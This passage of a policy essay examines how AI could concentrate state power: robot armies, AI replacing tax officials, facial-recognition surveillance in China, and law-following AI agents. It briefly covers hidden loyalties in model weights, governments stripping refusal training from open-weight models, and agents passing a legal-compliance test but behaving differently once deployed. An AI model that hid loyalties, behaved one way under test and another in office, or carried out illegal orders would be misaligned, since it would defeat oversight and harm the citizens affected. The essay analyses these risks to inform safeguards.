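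Published weights could also make secret loyalties easier to find, since anyone can study the weights. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data and code as well, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the army's robots run the file they examined and not a modified copy. They could compare the two files' digital fingerprints, but only if the army let them check the robots.

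Open weights, however, remove the supplier as a possible check on the government. A company that sells a closed model to an army can write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse certain orders, and the government cannot change either on its own. A government that downloads the weights does not depend on a supplier, and it can remove the refusals for little money. Relying on the supplier is risky too, because a company able to block a president's illegal order might also be able to block a legal one.

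Copying an AI model does not copy the robots it controls, so a government with 1,000 robots keeps its advantage over opponents with ten, even if both use the same model. Opponents can run small models on commercial drones, and a few dozen of these drones could kill an official or damage a power station. They would need far more machines to stop an army from occupying a capital, and the police can confiscate those machines. Citizens facing a human army could also try to persuade some of the soldiers to change sides. If robots replaced the soldiers, citizens would have to persuade the few people who command the robots or break into the software.

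## Replacing officials

A ruler with a robot army would still have to pay for it. Early modern rulers paid for their armies through administrations that took decades to build. Officials had to find out who owned what, work out what each person owed, collect it and hear complaints. They had their own interests, and many kept part of the money or ignored orders they disliked. AI models could do much of this work for less money, without taking a share.

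### The price of control

The domestic part of Gennaioli and Voth's model shows why rulers tolerated local power holders, such as noblemen, for so long. In the model, a country consists of many districts, and the power holder in each one sets the taxes and keeps them. Goods that cross from one district to another are taxed in both, so people trade little. When the ruler takes over a district, he sets a single tax low enough for trade to continue and keeps the revenue.

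The power holder resists, and the ruler has to crush him or buy him off. He starts with the weakest opponents and moves on to more stubborn ones, which is why the cost grows with the square of the revenue (R). He pays this cost once and then collects the revenue in two periods. Without war, he chooses R to maximize

2R − c × R²

where c sets the size of that cost, as before. The best choice is the peacetime revenue of 1/c, so halving c doubles revenue, at least until he controls every district. If c is 0.01, he raises 100 in each period and spends 100 on overcoming resistance. If c falls to 0.005, he raises 200 and spends 200. When control gets cheaper, he buys more of it.

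Salaries are not part of c, but they are easy to add. If running the administration takes a share s of the revenue, the best choice becomes (1 − s)/c. Suppose AI cuts that share from 20% to 5%. Revenue then rises by 19%, much less than the ruler would gain from halving c. The ruler therefore benefits less from saving on salaries than from no longer depending on the people who control taxation locally.

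After Prussia conquered Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the province's annual tax revenue. According to Gennaioli and Voth, scholars generally credit two changes for the increase. Prussia used salaried officials instead of tax farmers, private contractors who collected taxes for a profit, and it suppressed the Silesian Estates, which had represented regional interests. France, by contrast, kept its tax farmers until the Revolution.

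AI could do the work of Prussia's salaried officials, but it could not have dissolved the Estates. It would lower c mainly where local power holders are hard to remove because only they know who owns the land and what it yields. A ruler who can get this information from satellite images and bank records no longer needs to bargain for it. But a power holder with his own troops would be as hard to remove as before.

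If c halves for two rival rulers, both double their revenue, and their odds in the contest formula stay the same. A state gains on its rivals only if its c falls further than theirs.

### Clerks, inspectors and AI

A model can compare a declared income with property records, check an application against the rules and draft the decision. It can also monitor the officials who remain. Suppose a tax collector takes one bribe a month, and an inspector examines 2% of the collector's decisions and detects every bribe among them. The chance of catching the collector within a year is about 22%. A model that checks every decision but detects only 30% of the bribes would have about a 99% chance of catching the collector in the same period.

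Governments have big plans for AI, but the gains measured so far are small. In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil servants, about 15% of the total, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports that some ministries and agencies could lose up to 60% of their staff, while the police and defence are exempt. France tested an AI assistant for ten months before offering it to all public workers. The assistant cut time spent on writing by about 12% and on summarizing documents by 16%. The French government says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

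The Dutch figure is a target, and Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, points out that the government hired more people after earlier cuts. The US tax agency lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the remaining staff, as Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. The cuts came before the plan, so they do not show that AI can do the work of the people who left.

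Paper records also slow governments down. In February 2025 almost 10% of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records, and a model cannot process a file that exists only on paper. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found in September 2025 that governments trailed private companies in using AI and that many government AI projects never got beyond a pilot.

### Facial recognition and protest

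Watching a population used to take even more people than taxing it. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese surveillance, describes a national network of 20 million cameras. If one person can follow 20 screens, monitoring every camera takes a million people on every shift. Facial recognition software removes most of that work.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether such software helps a government keep control, and it covers China in the years before chatbots. It compared 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

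Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. A booming local economy might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest predicted by the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home while others protest elsewhere. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

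It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so places with more police AI may also have more protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose in each place when the weather favoured protest. One standard deviation more police AI cut this rise by a quarter, and an equal increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result was not simply due to well-run local governments. However, the estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and with some sets of controls it is significant only at the 10% level.

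A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have and had become three times as likely to start exporting.

Newer research supports the main finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, located cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some a street or two away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police identify organizers and stop them before a protest grows.

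Yet *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni et al., 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising. In 2022, protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. This is consistent with the other studies, because surveillance can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause even more. But it is evidence against the idea that software can replace a population's consent.

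China still needs people to watch its citizens. Many of its newer AI systems rely on "grid workers", who are each paid to monitor a few streets and report what they see through an app, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, calls the current system corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and says the Communist Party wants one that needs little human participation.

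Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter more in countries that never had such a network of informants. China took decades to build its network, but other governments can now buy much of the equipment as a package. In the model, c falls most for rulers who could not afford to watch their people at all before.

### Officials who delay, leak or refuse

A large administration also limits the ruler it serves. Civilian officials can object to an order, as the military lawyers in Seoul did. They can also deliberately lose a file, ask for the order in writing or call a journalist. If an illegal plan needs 200 officials and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 87%, compared with 10% if the plan needs only ten officials.

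Officials also have selfish reasons to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that American officials who break the law can go to prison and that their victims can sometimes sue them. An AI agent has no freedom or money to lose. If its developers have trained it only to serve its boss, its main reason to obey the law is to keep the boss out of trouble.

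One example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and in some states the law protects the government itself from such claims.

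The danger is greatest when a country's leader gives the order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the government and has them follow presidential directives with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, which makes it easier to replace them.

But reluctant officials also hold up lawful orders from elected governments, and some of the local power holders in Gennaioli and Voth's model block reform to keep their income. A good replacement for these officials would stop illegal orders without holding up lawful ones.

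### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use only AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, which earlier writers assumed would be necessary. The agents would have legal duties of their own without the full rights of a legal person, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

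Punishing someone after an AI agent breaks the law would not be enough, because governments and their officials have so many immunities. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing agents before they take on powerful government jobs and rejecting those that score too low. Courts could also cancel decisions made by agents that don't follow the law, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that has not passed the test.

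O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the simpler answer, keeping AI out of government, would last. Citizens would miss out on better services, foreign rivals would use AI anyway, and a government may need trusted AI systems to supervise the untrusted ones that companies build.

Their plan also has weaknesses. An agent might pass the test and then behave differently in office. A ruler who controls the legislature can make an abuse legal, and the agent would then carry it out faithfully. A government that holds the weights could also retrain the agent after the test, as it could retrain the army's robots.

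Other safeguards spread control among more people. Governments could buy their AI from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends for armies. This works less well if the suppliers have all adapted the same open-weight model, because every version may have the same faults.

Suppliers often cannot see what a government does with their models, because many contracts forbid them to keep any data. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore proposes that legislatures do much of the monitoring. They could require agencies to log everything their AI systems do, have software report suspicious entries to a court or a committee, and protect officials who report secret abuses to legislators. Such logs could reveal more than what most officials write down. But legislators would need AI to read them, and a ruler planning an abuse would try to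 keep the most important ones secret.

### A civil service for a small state

The same technology could help states that were always too small for a full administration, because some administrative costs hardly depend on population. Suppose every state needs 50 specialists in tax law, customs and public accounts, at $100,000 each. That comes to $50 a head in a country of 100,000 people and 10 cents a head in a country of 50 million. If AI does nine tenths of the work at negligible cost, the small country saves $45 a head and the large one saves 9 cents.

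A country of 100,000 people could also obtain the equipment. One rack of chips can run about 300 copies of a model on long tasks, and together they would run for as many hours a year as 1,460 officials work. Some of that time would be spent on mistakes and checking, but a country that size needs far fewer than 1,460 tax specialists.

A tax office needs only enough compute to assess its own taxpayers, whereas an army needs more than its enemy has. Beyond that level, more chips add little to the tax office's work, and a rival state's bigger data centre does not make that work harder. Using a model a few months behind the best also matters less, except against tax cheats with newer models. Open weights should therefore narrow the gap between large and small states more in administration than in combat, where the richer side can keep buying drones and missiles.

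Few of the leading models come from Europe, and The Straits Times notes that European governments may not want to hand much of their civil service to American or Chinese products. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can at least avoid sending its citizens' records abroad.

Cities and associations could use freely copied AI models to keep accounts, divide costs and enforce their own rules. This would help alliances that fail because nobody can tell who has paid. It would not have saved the Hanseatic League, whose members did not want to pay for distant land.

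### Citizens with their own models

Citizens can use AI to check what officials decide. A model can go through a tax bill line by line, find any rule the office misread and write the appeal, which used to take an accountant or a lawyer. Australia's tax office and its main benefits agency are preparing for people to deal with them through AI agents, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026).

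Some offices already receive more requests than they can handle. A study by Chris Schmitz and colleagues, described in The Straits Times, found 84 cases of "agentic flooding" in 11 countries. The term refers to a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people have written with AI. Most cases involved chatbots drafting polished, legal-sounding text. Governments could charge a fee for each complaint, but the researchers warn that this could shut out people with genuine claims. Governments could also answer with their own AI, but then the side with more compute would again have an advantage.

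A flood of appeals can slow a government much as reluctant officials do, but it hampers good decisions as well as bad ones. It also works only if officials have to answer the appeals. A citizen with an excellent model can prove that a tax demand is wrong, but a judge still has to cancel it and the tax office has to obey the judge. Open weights could give ordinary people some of the legal help that only the rich used to have if the courts are independent, but if the ruler controls them, an appeal mainly helps the government identify who is complaining.

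Cheap administration therefore spreads power more evenly among states, because small states gain abilities that only large ones could afford, but it probably concentrates power within each state. A ruler can use AI models to replace officials who might have refused his orders. Citizens' own models make up for the loss of those officials only if a court or parliament can still overrule him.
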